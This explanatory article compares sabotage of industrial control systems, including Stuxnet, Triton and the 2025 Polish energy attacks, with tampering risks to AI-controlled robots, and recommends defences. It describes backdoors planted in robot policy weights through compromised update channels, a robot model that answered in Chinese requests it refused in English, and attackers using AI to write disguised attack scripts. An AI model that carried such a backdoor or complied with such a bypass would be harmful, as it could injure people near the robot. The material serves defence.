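# What Sabotage of Industrial Control Systems Teaches About Protecting AI-Controlled Robots from Tampering

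## Industrial controllers, safety systems and AI-controlled robots

An industrial control system (ICS) is the set of computers, networks and devices that run a physical process such as a power station or a waterworks. For decades most of these systems stood alone, with their own hardware and protocols, but that isolation has largely gone. Cheap standard networking is replacing the older equipment, which lets companies run plants remotely but also makes break-ins more likely, according to the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from NIST, the US standards institute. Since at least the 2000s, attackers have used such openings to alter the programs that run machinery. The best-known case is Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010 that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant.

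Robots are becoming similarly exposed to tampering, but for a different reason. In embodied AI, a learned system controls a physical body such as a robot, vehicle or drone, and its maker often expects to improve it after delivery by sending new software over a network. Anyone who could tamper with that software could change how the machine moves. Sabotage of industrial plants has a much longer public record than sabotage of robots, so it is the natural place to look for lessons. How well each lesson applies depends on how similar the corresponding parts of the machines are.

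### From sensor to valve

In a water tank that must stay about half full, a level sensor sends readings to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that reads sensors and drives pumps, valves or motors. The PLC compares each reading with a set point, the level the operators want, and computes how far to open the inlet valve. The valve moves, the level changes, and the sensor sends a new reading. NIST calls this a control loop and gives cycle times from milliseconds to minutes.

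Control logic is the program an engineer writes to make a particular PLC run a particular tank. It holds the plant's sequences, limits and calculations. It runs on top of the firmware, the low-level software stored in a device that starts it and runs its hardware. IEC 61511, the International Electrotechnical Commission's safety standard for the process industries (IEC, 2003), separates the two by who may change them. The manufacturer supplies the firmware, and the plant's own staff cannot modify it. *Towards Comprehensively Understanding the Run-time Security of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2022) likens firmware to an operating system, because a runtime inside it supervises the control logic as it executes. Altered firmware can therefore undermine control logic that is itself intact. A single PLC may also contain several pieces of firmware, according to *SoK* (2024), a survey of 133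 papers on PLC security.

Operators monitor the process and can change set points on a screen called the human-machine interface. Engineers write control logic and load it into the PLC from a separate computer, the engineering workstation. *Detecting Safety and Security Faults in PLC Systems with Data Provenance* (2019) describes a simple plant in which the sensors and valves connect to the PLC over a control network, while the screen, the workstation and the historian (a database of past readings) are on the corporate network. In such a plant, an intruder who gets into the company's office systems may only need to take over the workstation to rewrite the PLC's control logic.

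### The separate safety system

If the tank held a flammable liquid, a stuck valve could start a fire. Plants with hazards this serious add a safety instrumented system (SIS), a separate set of sensors, controllers and valves that shuts a process down when it becomes dangerous. The SIS acts only when a measurement crosses a preset threshold. It then brings the process to a safe state, which is a condition, such as stopped and unpowered, in which a machine cannot cause the harm in question.

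An SIS is designed to respond when the ordinary controls fail, among other events, so a fault that disables both leaves the plant with no automatic protection. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) therefore expects plants to account for anything the two systems share, including power supplies, wiring routes and maintenance procedures. For equipment that carries both safety and non-safety functions, the IEC requires that neither a failure of the non-safety functions nor programming access to them can cause a dangerous failure of the safety functions. The rule on programming access would work equally well as a security rule.

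Some newer designs integrate control and safety systems instead of separating them. NIST describes such systems, in some cases a single device from one vendor, that let the safety side pass information to the control side. The 61508 Association (2023), an industry group for functional safety, warns that the independence of the two sides is harder to demonstrate when control and safety code run in the same controller and engineers access both from a shared workstation.

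Engineers grade a safety function by its safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. For functions that act only on occasion, the general standard IEC 61508 defines each level by the average probability that the function fails when something calls on it. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) gives the bands:

| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|
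| SIL 1 | at least 10⁻², below 10⁻¹ | more than 10, up to 100 |
| SIL 2 | at least 10⁻³, below 10⁻² | more than 100, up to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | at least 10⁻⁴, below 10⁻³ | more than 1,000, up to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | at least 10⁻⁵, below 10⁻⁴ | more than 10,000, up to 100,000 |

Risk reduction is the reciprocal of the probability that the safety function fails when needed. If the ordinary controls would let a tank overfill once a year, a SIL 2 function cuts that to once every 100 to 1,000 years.

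The probabilities come from failure rates and test intervals. If a valve develops hidden dangerous faults at a rate of λ per hour and a crew tests it every T hours, a fault stays hidden for half an interval on average, so the chance that the valve has failed at a random moment is roughly λT/2. With the failure rate in the Association's worked example, 2.1 per million hours, and a yearly test, that chance is about 0.009. If a second valve could also close the same pipe and the two failed independently, the chance that both had failed would be about 1 in 8,000. In the example it is 1 in 950, because the Association assumes that a tenth of the dangerous faults strike both valves at once. These shared faults account for about nine-tenths of the result. The complete function, with three pressure sensors and a logic unit in front of the valves, has a risk reduction of 777, which is in the SIL 2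 band. When the Association allows for tests that miss some faults and corrects further for shared ones, the figure drops to 295.

These calculations do not cover sabotage, so a high SIL is not evidence that a system resists tampering. The IEC restricts the statistics to random hardware failures, which occur at predictable rates, and excludes failures caused by mistakes in design or software. An attacker is even less predictable, and can look for a fault that redundant parts share. In the worked example, the logic unit contributes about two parts in a million to the probability of failure, by far the smallest share. Yet Triton, malware that investigators found at a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017, targeted the safety controller.

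### From camera to motor

An AI-controlled robot also has a control loop, with a learned model in the middle. This model, called the policy, turns the robot's observations and instructions into actions. Training sets the policy's weights, the numbers that determine what it does. In practice, the weights are a large file or a set of files.

*WB-WAM* (2026) describes one such robot in detail, a Unitree G1 humanoid with two dexterous hands. The policy takes a camera image, an instruction in words and measurements of the robot's posture, and returns a plan of 32 short steps. The robot carries out the first 20 at a rate of 20 per second, then takes a new image and plans again, so it acts on each image for one second. A learned tracking controller follows the planned body movements at 50 cycles a second, and a separate loop sends commands to the motors 500 times a second. Commands for the hands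 bypass the encoder that feeds the tracking controller and go directly to the joints.

Other humanoids divide the work similarly. *CLIFT* (2026) uses Gemini Robotics On-Device, a Google DeepMind policy, to set arm targets and a walking direction, and leaves balance to a second learned controller. *HAF-VLA* (2026) uses a deployment wrapper, a layer of conventional code, to convert the policy's commands into inputs for each robot's own controllers. The same interface works on two generations of humanoid. Tampering with the robot's software could therefore mean changing the policy's weights, the balance controller's weights or a line in the wrapper. The policy can also run off the robot. In *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* (2026), a policy on a remote server sends a small arm its joint targets, ten steps at a time. The policy file to protect is then on the server, and the network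 connection becomes part of the control loop.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From bits to atoms*, a survey of safety in embodied AI, sort all these parts into four layers:

- Layer 1, physical interaction: sensors, motors, power supply and low-level communication.
- Layer 2, system and middleware: the operating system, the drivers and the middleware, which is software such as ROS 2 that carries messages between a robot's programs.
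- Layer 3, algorithm and decision: perception, planning and control, including the policy.
- Layer 4, cloud-edge and data: training infrastructure, fleet data and the services that send out updates.

They offer the scheme as an aid to analysis, and its logical boundaries need not match physical ones. For example, much of Layer 3 in the arm with the remote policy runs on somebody else's computer.

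The update channel is the whole path by which new firmware, software or weights reach a deployed device. It begins in Layer 4 and can deliver changes to every layer below. In one of the routes to physical harm that Feng and colleagues trace, a compromised update plants a backdoor in the policy weights, a hidden behaviour that appears only under a condition its author chose. The unsafe movement comes much later and somewhere else. Secure boot is an established defence for firmware in which each stage of start-up verifies the next before handing over control. Weights typically load after that sequence has finished, so, according to the survey, they need a separate check.

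### Where the comparison holds and where it is weak

The robot's nearest equivalent to an SIS is a safety layer, which is hardware or simple software that limits or stops the robot regardless of what its main controller commands. The other parts correspond as follows.

| In the plant | In the robot | Where the pairing is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Level or pressure sensor | Cameras and joint sensors | A level reading is one number with known limits. An image means nothing until a model interprets it. |
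| PLC | On-board computers and motor controllers | A robot spreads the work over several computers, and one may be a remote server. |
| Control logic | Policy weights | Engineers can read control logic. Nobody can read weights in that way. |
| Firmware | Firmware | This is the closest match, but a check on firmware does not extend to the weights. |
| Operator's screen | Fleet dashboard or remote-control display | Plant operators watch one process all day. One person may oversee many robots. |
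| Engineering workstation | Fleet server | A workstation typically serves one site. A fleet server can send the same file to every robot. |
| Safety instrumented system | Safety layer | An SIS has its own sensors and valves. A safety layer may share the robot's sensors, power and motors. |

The parallel between control logic and policy weights is the most important one and also the loosest. An engineer who suspects tampering with a PLC can retrieve its program, compare it with the approved copy, find the line that differs and work out what it does. Comparing two weight files shows just as reliably that they differ, but not what the robot will do as a result. Control logic also seldom needs updating, as *Towards Comprehensively Understanding the Run-time Security of Programmable Logic Controllers* notes, so an unexpected change is itself a warning. Weights, however, can change routinely. *CLIFT*,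 for example, is a method for repeatedly fine-tuning a humanoid's policy.

The comparison between a plant's SIS and a robot's safety layer has a different weakness. In many plants the safe state is a closed valve, which stays closed without active control. IEC also recognises safe states that last only while something keeps controlling the process, but describes safety systems that work by continuous control as rare in the process industries. Legged robots and drones commonly need such control to stay safe. If a walking humanoid loses power, it falls, perhaps onto the person the stop was meant to protect. The SIL bands above also fit robots poorly, because they use probability of failure on demand, which HSE reserves for functions that act no more than about once a year. A warehouse robot might make a protective stop several times in a shift, and HSE measures functions that act more often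 in dangerous failures per hour.

### Accidents, adversaries and altered weights

Safety traditionally concerns accidents, and security concerns adversaries. Feng and colleagues remark that the Chinese word *anquan* covers both, and that accidents and attacks often have the same consequences in a robot. For example, a false reading from a laser sensor can cause the same collision whether it comes from a stray reflection or an attacker's laser. The distinction still matters to a defender because adversaries, unlike accidents, adapt to defences. Safety and security can also conflict. NIST considers a security measure unacceptable in a plant if it impairs safety, and a tamper check that froze a robot halfway through lifting a patient would break that rule.

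An attacker can steal a model's weights or alter them, and protecting against one does not necessarily protect against the other. Theft is a loss of confidentiality. The owner loses a valuable asset when someone copies the file, but the robot behaves exactly as before. Alteration is a loss of integrity, and it can change what the robot does around people. Feng and colleagues list OpenVLA, a robot policy with openly published weights. Anyone may download those weights, so there is no reason to keep them secret, but a robot that runs OpenVLA still depends on its own copy being the right one. Industrial sabotage has worked by altering systems, so its lessons apply far more to the integrity of weights than to their secrecy.

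An owner has to know what these parts are before protecting them. IEC requires plants to have procedures for uniquely identifying every hardware and software component of an SIS and for preventing unauthorised items from entering service. The equivalent for a robot would be a written inventory of each firmware image, program and weight file, with its version, where it is stored, and which people or servers can replace it. The inventory would also record which stopping functions still work if all of those files are wrong. An owner can test the inventory by taking one robot out of service and checking every entry against the machine.

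## Deciding which attacks to plan for and closing the ways in

An inventory lists the files that someone could alter. To protect those files, an owner also needs some idea of who might try to alter them, how much effort they would spend and how they would get in. Most of the evidence comes from industrial plants, because public information about robots mostly covers flaws that researchers found.

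### The main public cases since 2000

| Date | Target | What the attackers reached | Physical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2000 | Maroochy sewage system, Australia | Radio-controlled pumping stations | About 800,000 litres of raw sewage spilled |
| Discovered 2010 | Uranium enrichment plant, Iran (Stuxnet) | PLCs that ran the centrifuges | Roughly 1,000 centrifuges damaged, by outside estimates |
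| Reported 2014 | Steel mill, Germany | Office network, then production controls | A blast furnace could not shut down properly, with heavy damage |
| December 2015 | Three electricity distributors, Ukraine | Operators' screens and substation equipment | About 225,000 customers lost power for up to six hours |
| December 2016 | Transmission substation, Kyiv (Industroyer) | Circuit-breaker controls | Part of the city lost power for about an hour |
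| 2017 | Petrochemical plant, Saudi Arabia (Triton) | Safety controllers | The plant shut down |
| April 2022 | No known victim (Pipedream) | A toolkit for several makes of controller, found before use | None |
| November 2023 | Water station, Aliquippa, Pennsylvania | One internet-connected PLC | Staff switched to manual control and supply continued |
| January 2024 | District heating, Lviv, Ukraine (FrostyGoop) | Heating controllers | More than 600 apartment buildings lost heat for about two days |
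| December 2025 | About 30 wind and solar sites, Poland | Grid-connection equipment | Grid operators lost contact with sites, but generation continued |
| December 2025 | Smaller heat and power plant, Poland | PLCs and network devices | A steam turbine stopped for a short time |
| July 2026 | Small generator, UK | Not public | Offline for four days |
| From July 2026 | Dozens of water facilities, United States | Mostly internet-connected PLCs | Flooding and loss of water pressure |

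Most of these attacks caused a stoppage or a spill, and staff had the process running again within days. Lasting damage to heavy machinery is rarer. The centrifuges and the blast furnace are the two clear examples, and both attacks required detailed knowledge of the plant.

### What an attack costs

The security firm Symantec estimated that Stuxnet took five to ten core developers about six months, not counting testers and managers. Those developers had to know which controllers and motor drives the enrichment plant used. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security reported that the intruders at the German steel mill understood industrial control and the production process in addition to office computers. Intruders were in the Ukrainian power companies' networks for at least six months before the 2015 blackout. The security firm Dragos found that the attackers in Lviv probably got in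 through a router that someone had broken into nine months before the heating failed.

Much of what attackers learn in such an operation applies to only one site, but some later tools work more widely. Industroyer could operate grid equipment that used any of several standard protocols, and FrostyGoop could send commands to any device that used one very common protocol. But the attackers still had to find out what a command would do at a particular plant.

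Vitek Boden, who attacked the Maroochy sewage system, already knew the system from working for the contractor that installed its radio-controlled equipment. According to NIST, he broke in by radio on as many as 46 occasions over two months. His equipment was cheap, and the system accepted his commands as if they came from one of its own stations.

Opportunistic attackers start instead from whatever devices an internet search turns up. The controller at Aliquippa was on the open internet and, US agencies believed, probably still had its default password. Most or all of the 2026 intrusions at US utilities also involved internet-connected controllers, according to The Next Web's *Iran-linked hackers shut down a UK power plant for four days*. Such an attack needs little time and almost no knowledge of the plant. It also gives the attacker less control over the outcome, which is often just a stopped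 pump or an overflowing tank. For walking robots and drones, though, even a sudden stop may be unsafe.

### From a wind farm to a turbine

On the morning of 29 December 2025, a steam turbine and the process-water treatment equipment stopped at a Polish plant that supplies heat to about 50,000 people. Contractors were working on site, so the company assumed that one of their engineers had made a mistake and reported the event only for information. CERT Polska, one of Poland's national incident response teams, knew of attacks on other energy sites that day, so it investigated for more than three months. Its *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published in August 2026, traces the attack back to a wind farm.

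The wind farm had a combined firewall and remote-access gateway that anyone on the internet could reach, and its accounts needed no second factor. From there the intruders got into a mobile router. Its SIM card connected the wind farm to a private mobile network, which the regional grid operator used to communicate with generating sites. A misconfiguration let any device on that network connect to any other. On 18 December the intruders began searching the network, and they found a PLC at the heat and power plant that still had its factory password. That PLC was also connected to the plant's control network.

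The intruders spent a week looking around. They tried to log in to the plant's firewall, failed, and failed again three days later. On Christmas Day they connected to three PLCs. On 29 December they were active from about 5:30 to 10:10 in the morning. According to plant staff, the PLCs went into stop mode and had a new password that prevented anyone from restarting or reprogramming them. At about 7:30, while the intruders were still in the network, the operators began resetting the PLCs and reloading the control logic from backups, so the outage was short and customers lost neither heat nor electricity.

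The intruders stopped the turbine only eleven days after they first searched the mobile network, and they did not need to understand the turbine to do so. They clearly knew common makes of industrial equipment, but there is little sign that they understood this plant in depth. Their attempts to reach one make of motor drive failed, most likely because they had not studied its configuration closely enough.

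CERT Polska knows of no earlier attack that used a private mobile network to get into a plant. It found in surveys that the same configuration was common in Poland, and believes other countries use it widely too. The case matters for robots because many also have a mobile connection, and their owners may assume a network is safe because it is private.

### A British generator and a warning about AI

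Much less is public about the small British generator that a cyber attack put out of action in July 2026. The Telegraph and the Financial Times reported that hackers linked to Iran were responsible, according to Reuters' *UK briefs energy chiefs after Iran-linked cyber attack reports*. The Next Web notes that the British government confirmed an incident but has not formally blamed anyone. Zorz (2026) reports in *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* that Michael Shanks, the energy minister, called the site a "small-scale energy generator" without naming it. The Financial Times described it as a peaker plant, which runs for short periods when the grid needs extra power.

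Officials have not explained how the attackers got in, so other owners cannot tell which defence would have helped. But they can learn that small sites can be targets. A government source told the Telegraph that this site's output was "less than a rounding error compared to grid capacity".

In August 2026, five US agencies reported that attackers had used AI to write scripts disguised as ordinary monitoring tools (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*, 2026). The attackers searched for Siemens industrial controllers that were exposed to the internet and ran outdated software or had weak protection. Their targets included safety controllers. The agencies judged that this was probably reconnaissance and preparation for later disruption, and they did not link the scripts to any particular physical damage.

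The agencies also stated that AI was "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time" needed to write working attack tools. They gave no figures, but some reduction is plausible because the attackers drew on public information about known weaknesses, and current AI models are good at turning such information into code. The attacks still rely on exposed controllers and default passwords, so the same basic measures work against them, but owners have less time to put these measures in place.

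### What researchers have found in robots

*An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller* (Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues, 2017) examined an ABB controller that runs factory arms. The researchers found flaws that let an intruder on the network take full control. In tests, they changed control settings to make the arm stray slightly from its programmed path, which could spoil a product without any obvious sign of trouble. They also showed that an intruder could make the operator's display show the wrong state, so a person might approach an arm that was ready to move. ABB fixed the flaws. The team also searched the internet and found 28 industrial robots that anyone could reach directly.

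More recent disclosures involve robots that are used around people. The Chinese manufacturer Unitree sells four-legged and humanoid robots that are cheap enough for many universities and hobbyists to buy. In September 2025, the researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published a flaw in the Bluetooth connection that owners use to put a new robot on their Wi-Fi. The robots all used the same built-in keys, and someone within range could take complete control. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* describes this as the first major public exploit of a commercial humanoid that the magazine knew of. According to the researchers, a compromised robot could also find and take over others nearby without human help.

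In August 2026 the researcher Olivier Laflamme disclosed two more ways to take control of a Unitree humanoid, the G1 EDU, one of which started over Bluetooth. Part of the problem was that Unitree's cloud service would give a robot's secret key to anyone with a valid Unitree account, without checking that they owned the robot, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026). Laflamme showed that the attack could spread between robots, but tested this on only two robots in one room.

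Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) gives the later state of the fixes and covers two other makers.

| Robots | Consequence of the flaw | Response and state of the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Unitree Go2, B2, G1 and H1 (September 2025) | Complete control from Bluetooth range | Unitree stopped answering the researchers in July 2025. On 29 September it announced that most fixes were complete and would reach owners soon. |
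| Unitree G1 EDU (August 2026) | Complete control, in one case from Bluetooth range | Unitree fixed the cloud check in July 2026. New firmware followed on 1 September and reportedly blocks the attack, but Laflamme has not checked it. |
| Shark robot vacuums (2026) | Credentials from one vacuum could command others | SharkNinja fixed its cloud service in July 2026. Owners did not have to do anything. |
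| Ghost Robotics Vision 60 (2026) | Anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi could steer it without logging in | Spain's cybersecurity agency, INCIBE, knew of no fix. |

Unitree's response improved between the two disclosures. Makris and Finisterre first wrote to the company in May 2025 and gave up after months with little progress. Laflamme praised Unitree's security team for responding quickly and received $6,700 in rewards. But new flaws keep appearing. In October 2026, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026) listed another in the Go2, rated 9.4 out of 10 for severity, with no known exploitation.

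The most complete study of a single robot is *Beyond Model Jailbreak* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which examines the Go2 from its phone app to its circuit board and reports ten flaws, called the "Ten Deadly Sins". Five concern setup and connection, and include a key that every robot shares, a weak default password and a failure to check that the phone app is talking to the real server. Four are in the core software. They let other apps on the owner's phone send the robot commands, and let an attacker claim a robot before its buyer does or cancel the owner's registration. The tenth is an unprotected hardware port through which a person could copy or replace all the firmware.

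Only one of the ten flaws is in the AI model. The robot refused inappropriate requests in English but answered similar ones in Chinese. The team argues that such a bypass could lead to unsafe movement, though their examples are of insults and role play. The other nine flaws would exist even if the AI model behaved perfectly. Huang and colleagues consider them typical of robots in general, but they tested only this one model of robot, so they cannot establish that from this study.

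The same kinds of weakness turn up across many products. In December 2026, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference opened a database of disclosed flaws in robots, drones and related AI software. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that attackers could use 897 of the 1,134 assessed flaws over a network or from nearby, and that only 8 required touching the hardware. Attackers could use 167 of the 255 robot-specific flaws without a login or any action by the user. The group could confirm a fix for only 127 of the 255.

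AI is also making such flaws easier to find. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to look for weaknesses in consumer robots, including a lawnmower and a powered exoskeleton, and concluded that the work no longer requires deep knowledge of robot software. In a blog post for the security firm IOActive (2026), a co-author adds that the agent started with only each product's name and access to the robot. Some of the team work for the company that built the agent, so they have an interest in the result, but it fits what the US agencies observed among attackers on industrial controllers.

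As of early December 2026, there is no confirmed public case, at least outside warfare, in which someone altered a deployed robot's firmware, control software or weights to cause physical harm. The nearest case, a much milder one, came in May 2024, when intruders took over Ecovacs robot vacuums in several US cities, drove them around and shouted racist abuse through their speakers, as ABC News in Australia later reported. Ecovacs blamed account passwords that attackers had obtained elsewhere. The intruders appear to have misused the normal remote control without changing the robots' software.

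### Identical machines, close to people

Industrial attackers often had to study one particular plant for months, but someone attacking a robot can buy the same model and practise on it at home. Much of what they learn may also apply to other models, because the Go2, B2, G1 and H1 share common firmware, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025).

An attack that works on many identical robots can take much less work per machine than an attack on a single plant. Suppose an attack takes *D* hours to develop, works on *n* machines and takes another *t* hours for each one. The attacker then spends *D*/*n* + *t* hours per machine. Symantec's estimate for Stuxnet comes to roughly 5,000 to 10,000 hours of development for one plant. If the same effort produced an attack on 10,000 identical robots, development would take between half an hour and an hour per robot. The additional time, *t*, could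 be close to zero if the attack spread from robot to robot or through the maker's cloud service. One researcher watched a single region of Shark's cloud service for a day and saw more than 1.5 million serial numbers. He did not break into those vacuums, but the count suggests how many machines can depend on one service.

An attacker also needs less knowledge to do harm with a robot. To damage a blast furnace, an attacker has to understand how the furnace works and what its safety systems will do. A humanoid may already be standing next to someone, and a sudden movement or a fall could injure them. Anyone who owns the same model can learn how it moves.

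The third difference is physical access. Plants have fences and guards, whereas customers, tenants, repairers and previous owners may all have handled a robot. Through a port like the one on the Go2, any of them could have replaced its firmware, and Huang and colleagues point out that the rightful owner could not then verify the software. The owner may also tamper with the robot, for example to remove a speed limit. Few disclosed flaws require physical access to exploit, but this may partly reflect what researchers choose to look for.

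Some differences between robots and industrial plants favour the defender. A robot vacuum stores far less energy than a chemical plant, and even a humanoid can hurt only the people near it, so a serious attack would probably need many robots or a particularly dangerous task. Identical machines are also easier to repair. SharkNinja closed its flaw for every customer with one change to its cloud service, while the Polish plant's operators had to restore their controllers themselves. The industrial cases are therefore a good guide to how attackers get in, but not to how many machines a working attack can reach.

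### Which cases become public

The table of industrial cases is not a representative sample, because an attack becomes public only if someone notices it, recognises it as an attack and decides to talk about it. The attack on the second Polish plant almost went unrecognised. The owner blamed a contractor for the stoppage, and the intruders destroyed data on the PLC they had used to get in. The other PLCs had to be reset to restart the plant, which erased their logs. Without the better-known attacks on the same day, the stoppage might still be blamed on an engineer's mistake.

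The British case became public through a newspaper. According to the Telegraph's government source, the generator was well below the size at which operators must by law report cyber incidents. The National Cyber Security Centre had apparently received no reports of outages from regulated power stations, according to The Irish Times' *Iran-linked hackers accused of cyberattack that shut down British power plant* (2026). Zorz, also citing the Telegraph, writes that the incident did reach the centre. Both accounts can be true if the generator was too small for its operator to be regulated. Official statistics that cover only regulated operators would miss the incident whether or not it reached the centre.

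The public evidence on robots is biased in a different way, because most of it comes from researchers, who study what they can afford. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, whose company specialises in robot security, told IEEE Spectrum that researchers focus on Unitree mainly because its robots are available and cheap. A long list of Unitree flaws is therefore weak evidence that other makers' robots are safer. The lack of confirmed sabotage is weak evidence that nobody has tried, because the owner of a robot that knocks someone over will probably suspect a malfunction and may have no logs that could reveal tampering.

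### What to plan for first

An owner should first plan for the opportunistic attacker who finds a reachable device or an unchanged password. This attack is the easiest to carry out, and AI is making it easier. It has already caused physical effects at several plants. The owner should next plan for someone within radio range, because researchers have repeatedly shown that this is enough to take over a robot, and for the former employee or contractor who still has working credentials, as at Maroochy.

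A long operation against one household or warehouse is less likely, because few single sites would be worth the effort. The maker is a much better target because its cloud service and update channel reach every robot it has sold. An attacker could spend months on them, and the effort per robot would still be small. Makers should plan for that kind of attack, though owners can do little about it. Owners whose robots do dangerous or politically sensitive work should also plan for it.

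### Closing the ways in

No robot, fleet server or remote-control console should accept connections directly from the internet. Owners need to check this themselves, because a supplier may have opened a connection for maintenance. NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA warn that plant owners who rely on outside service providers may not realise their controllers are exposed. Robots that connect through a SIM card need the same caution. CERT Polska advises plants to treat a private mobile network they cannot inspect as if it were the internet, and allow only the connections the work requires.

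Each robot needs its own credentials. Attackers used a default password to get into the Polish plant, and a key that every unit shares is worse, since the owner cannot change it and one leak exposes the whole product line. Buyers should ask the maker how the robot proves its identity and what happens if someone extracts the keys from another unit. Huang and colleagues recommend keys that are unique to each device and rooted in its hardware. Makers also have to verify ownership in their cloud services, because a unique key offers no protection if the service gives it to someone who doesn't own the robot.

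Anyone who connects remotely should need a second factor, such as a security key, as well as a password. This covers staff who drive the robots, the maker's support engineers and anyone who can send files to the fleet. A second factor would have made entry harder at the Polish wind farm, and probably in the Ecovacs case too. Software that logs in automatically cannot use a second factor in the same way, so it needs its own keys with narrow permissions. Owners should cancel credentials on the day an employee or contractor leaves.

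Local radio needs the same care as the internet. A robot should accept setup messages only from a device authenticated as the owner's, and ideally only after someone presses a button on the robot. Owners of a robot with a known Bluetooth flaw can follow Mayoral-Vilches's advice to turn Bluetooth off and keep the robot on an isolated Wi-Fi network. But a private Wi-Fi network is not enough by itself. Anyone who joined the Vision 60's network could give the robot commands, including the emergency stop. Remote stop commands therefore need authentication, but a physical stop button must work for anyone standing next to the robot.

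Finally, one robot should not be able to control another. CERT Polska recommends blocking connections between devices on a private mobile network unless they have a specific reason to communicate. In a warehouse, robots could report their positions to a fleet server without accepting commands or files from each other. The separation has to extend to the cloud, since one Shark vacuum could command another without being on the same local network. Separating the robots also makes the fleet server more important, so it needs the strictest access rules.

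These measures reduce the number of people who can reach a robot, but they do not help if the robot accepts a harmful file from a trusted source. One Unitree flaw would let an attacker alter firmware updates that the robots then accept as genuine, according to *CVE-2026-1442* in the US National Vulnerability Database.

An owner can show that the ways in are closed by having an independent tester try them. The tester should search from the internet and from the robots' mobile network, and find no service that accepts a login or a command without the required protection. They should be unable to change a robot's settings from an unregistered phone within radio range. They should then be given full control of one robot, including its stored keys, and still be unable to command another. The owner's records should show that no two robots share a credential, that every remote login by a person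 used a second factor, and that each account belongs to someone who still needs it. The tester should repeat the work after any major update, because new software can reopen an old way in.

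## Isolating the safety system: the Triton attack

A machine's safety system should prevent an accident even if an intruder takes over the main controls, but it can do so only if the intruder cannot change it too. In 2017, intruders at a Saudi petrochemical plant were able to change the safety system. They installed malware called Triton, or TRISIS, which was the first publicly known to target a safety instrumented system, according to Dragos' *TRISIS Malware* (2017).

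US officials have not named the plant. Hart Energy notes that earlier reports identified it as Petro Rabigh, a refinery and chemical complex on the Red Sea coast. The plant's safety controllers were Triconex models from the French company Schneider Electric.

### Two unexplained shutdowns

On a Saturday evening in June 2017, a safety controller took part of the plant offline, though everything else seemed to be working normally, according to E&E News. The plant's owner sent the controller's main processors to a Schneider laboratory in California, where engineers found no fault and returned them. Schneider later told Dark Reading that disconnecting the power had cleared the memory, leaving no evidence of an attack (*Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known*, 2019). Julian Gutmanis, who investigated the second shutdown, said that the first investigation had covered mechanics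 and engineering but not cybersecurity, according to CyberScoop's *Trisis investigator says Saudi plant outage could have been prevented* (2019). The intruders therefore had two more months in the plant's networks.

The second shutdown came at 7:43 p.m. on 4 August. Again the engineers in the control room saw nothing unusual. This time the malware had reached six controllers, which protected processes such as burner management and sulphur recovery. A failure in these processes could cause an explosion or release toxic hydrogen sulphide. The plant stayed down for more than a week.

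Engineers looked further and found unexpected traffic between the office network and the engineering workstations. A team from Saudi Aramco, a part-owner of the plant, discovered the attack tools on one of those workstations. At first the team could not rule out an insider. The plant then hired the security firm FireEye to remove the intruders. When the plant began requiring login codes sent by text message, the intruders captured codes by changing phone numbers in the company's contact lists. Later they got back into a file server to learn how the plant had responded, according to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022).

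### How the intruders reached the safety controllers

Public accounts differ on how and when the intruders first got in. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Targets Sanctions Evasion Networks and Russian Technology Companies Enabling Putin's War* (2022) mentions phishing, while E&E News blames a badly configured firewall. The U.S. indictment describes a campaign that began in May 2017, but the head of Dragos has dated the first intrusion to 2014.

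The route inside the plant is clearer. The office and control networks were nominally separate, but Gutmanis found that poor configuration at the boundary let the intruders cross from one to the other. They then used stolen credentials and the server that stores past readings to reach an engineering workstation, according to Dark Reading's *Indictment of Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm*. That workstation belonged to the ordinary control system but was also connected to the safety controllers.

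Control Engineering's *Advice from the Triton cybersecurity incident* reports that the intruders also breached the ordinary control system, which came from a different vendor. Buying the two systems from different companies can protect against a design fault in one of them, but it offers much less protection if a single workstation connects to both.

The remaining physical barrier was a key switch on each Triconex controller. Engineers can load new control logic only when the key is in the "program" position, and staff should have returned it to "run" after each change. They had left some controllers in program mode while the plant was operating, and according to E&E News, those were the only ones the intruders could overwrite. Staff had also left the controller cabinets unlocked. Two analysts from the consultancy ARC, writing in Chemical Processing's *What Happens When Malware Targets Process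 Safety Systems?* (2018), thought that keeping the switch in "run" would very likely have been enough to prevent the attack.

### Whether the safety system worked

Each controller contains three processors that run the same logic and vote on the result. If one disagrees with the other two, the controller takes it out of service. This protects against random faults, such as a flipped bit in memory. In August, a comparison of the code in the redundant processors failed, and the controllers shut the plant down, according to Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure*. The FBI attributes the anomaly to bugs in Triton.

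Schneider said the system had shut the plant down as designed, while Gutmanis said the plant "got lucky". They were talking about different functions. The internal fault check worked, but the barriers against unauthorised changes failed. The process was running normally, so the main safety function, responding to a dangerous pressure or temperature, was never tested. The shutdown is therefore no evidence that the altered controllers would have responded to a real emergency.

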